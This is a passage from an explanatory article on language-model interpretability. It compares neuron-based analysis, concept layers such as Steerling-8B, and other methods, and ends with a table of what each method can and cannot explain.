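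AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using these descriptions, a judge could tell passages that activated a neuron from random passages with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a random passage is unlikely to resemble one that activates the neuron. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, passages about Utah would be a harder comparison.

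A stronger test used the descriptions to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers replaced the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much this repaired the damage caused by removing the neuron. For strong activations, it repaired 73 per cent of what was possible. The agents could also write text that activated a neuron more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

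*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay by Cammarata, estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in another Qwen model have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

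Even if most neurons are readable, a single prediction may involve too many of them for a person to follow. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Steerling-8B, by comparison, uses at most 160 concepts per token, plus a residual.

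Goodfire's figure also leaves out one expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than 7.8 per cent.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" both in passages about the author of a Gospel and in passages about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, though the two contexts have little in common. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1 per cent of the time or less.

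Their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests practical uses of chosen neurons. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

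It is unclear how far these findings extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders can't check whether they hold for leading labs' models with unpublished architectures. The post also notes that interpretability research originally aimed to explain and predict unexpected behaviour, which is harder than describing what neurons do on familiar text.

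This work weakens the contrast between built-in and post-hoc explanations. A neuron meets the nativeness condition without any special training, because the model computes with it. A concept layer gives each unit a name fixed in advance, so people can judge the unit against that name.

### What a concept layer leaves unexplained

Steerling-8B can show that "fishing" added 2 points to the logit for "lure", but not why its backbone gave "fishing" a high probability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts this limit and doesn't claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head. Researchers who want to explain the backbone still have to use post-hoc methods.

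A list of concepts fixed in advance can also miss the behaviour an auditor most needs to find. In the language-switching case, a unit for "Russian language" might have given an early warning. But it's hard to see which named concept would have revealed that Opus 4.6 was relying on an answer it had calculated before using the tool. That explanation concerns how information moved between tokens, and a concept layer shows only which concepts are active at each token.

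Unlabelled units can represent behaviour that the concept list omits, but naming them after training is as error-prone as naming a sparse autoencoder's directions.

The choice between built-in concepts and post-hoc explanations depends on the question, and the two can be used together. A hospital that wants doctors to correct specific findings has good reason to build those findings into the model as concepts. An auditor who receives a finished frontier model and doesn't know what may be wrong with it has to start with post-hoc methods.

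| Approach | Question it can answer | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Which parts of this input affect the score? | How the model uses them | Little computation per input |
| Probe | Do the hidden states contain information about this concept? | Whether the model uses it | Labelled examples for each concept |
| Concept activation vector | Would a small step towards this concept raise the score? | The effect of a large change | Labelled examples and gradients |
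| Sparse autoencoder | What recurring patterns might the hidden states contain? | Whether these are the model's own units | About 12 hours on one graphics processor for each autoencoder on a 2-billion-parameter model, plus naming the directions |
| Text description | What information might this hidden state contain, including unexpected information? | Which of the claims are true | Training two more language models, then checking claims by other means |
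| Neurons | What do particular units respond to and add? | How thousands of them work together | No extra model to train, but many units to describe and test |
| Concept layer | How much did each named concept add to the output, and what happens if someone changes it? | How the encoder detected the concepts, and anything the list omits | Concept labels, usually some training of the model, possible loss of accuracy, and tests for leakage |
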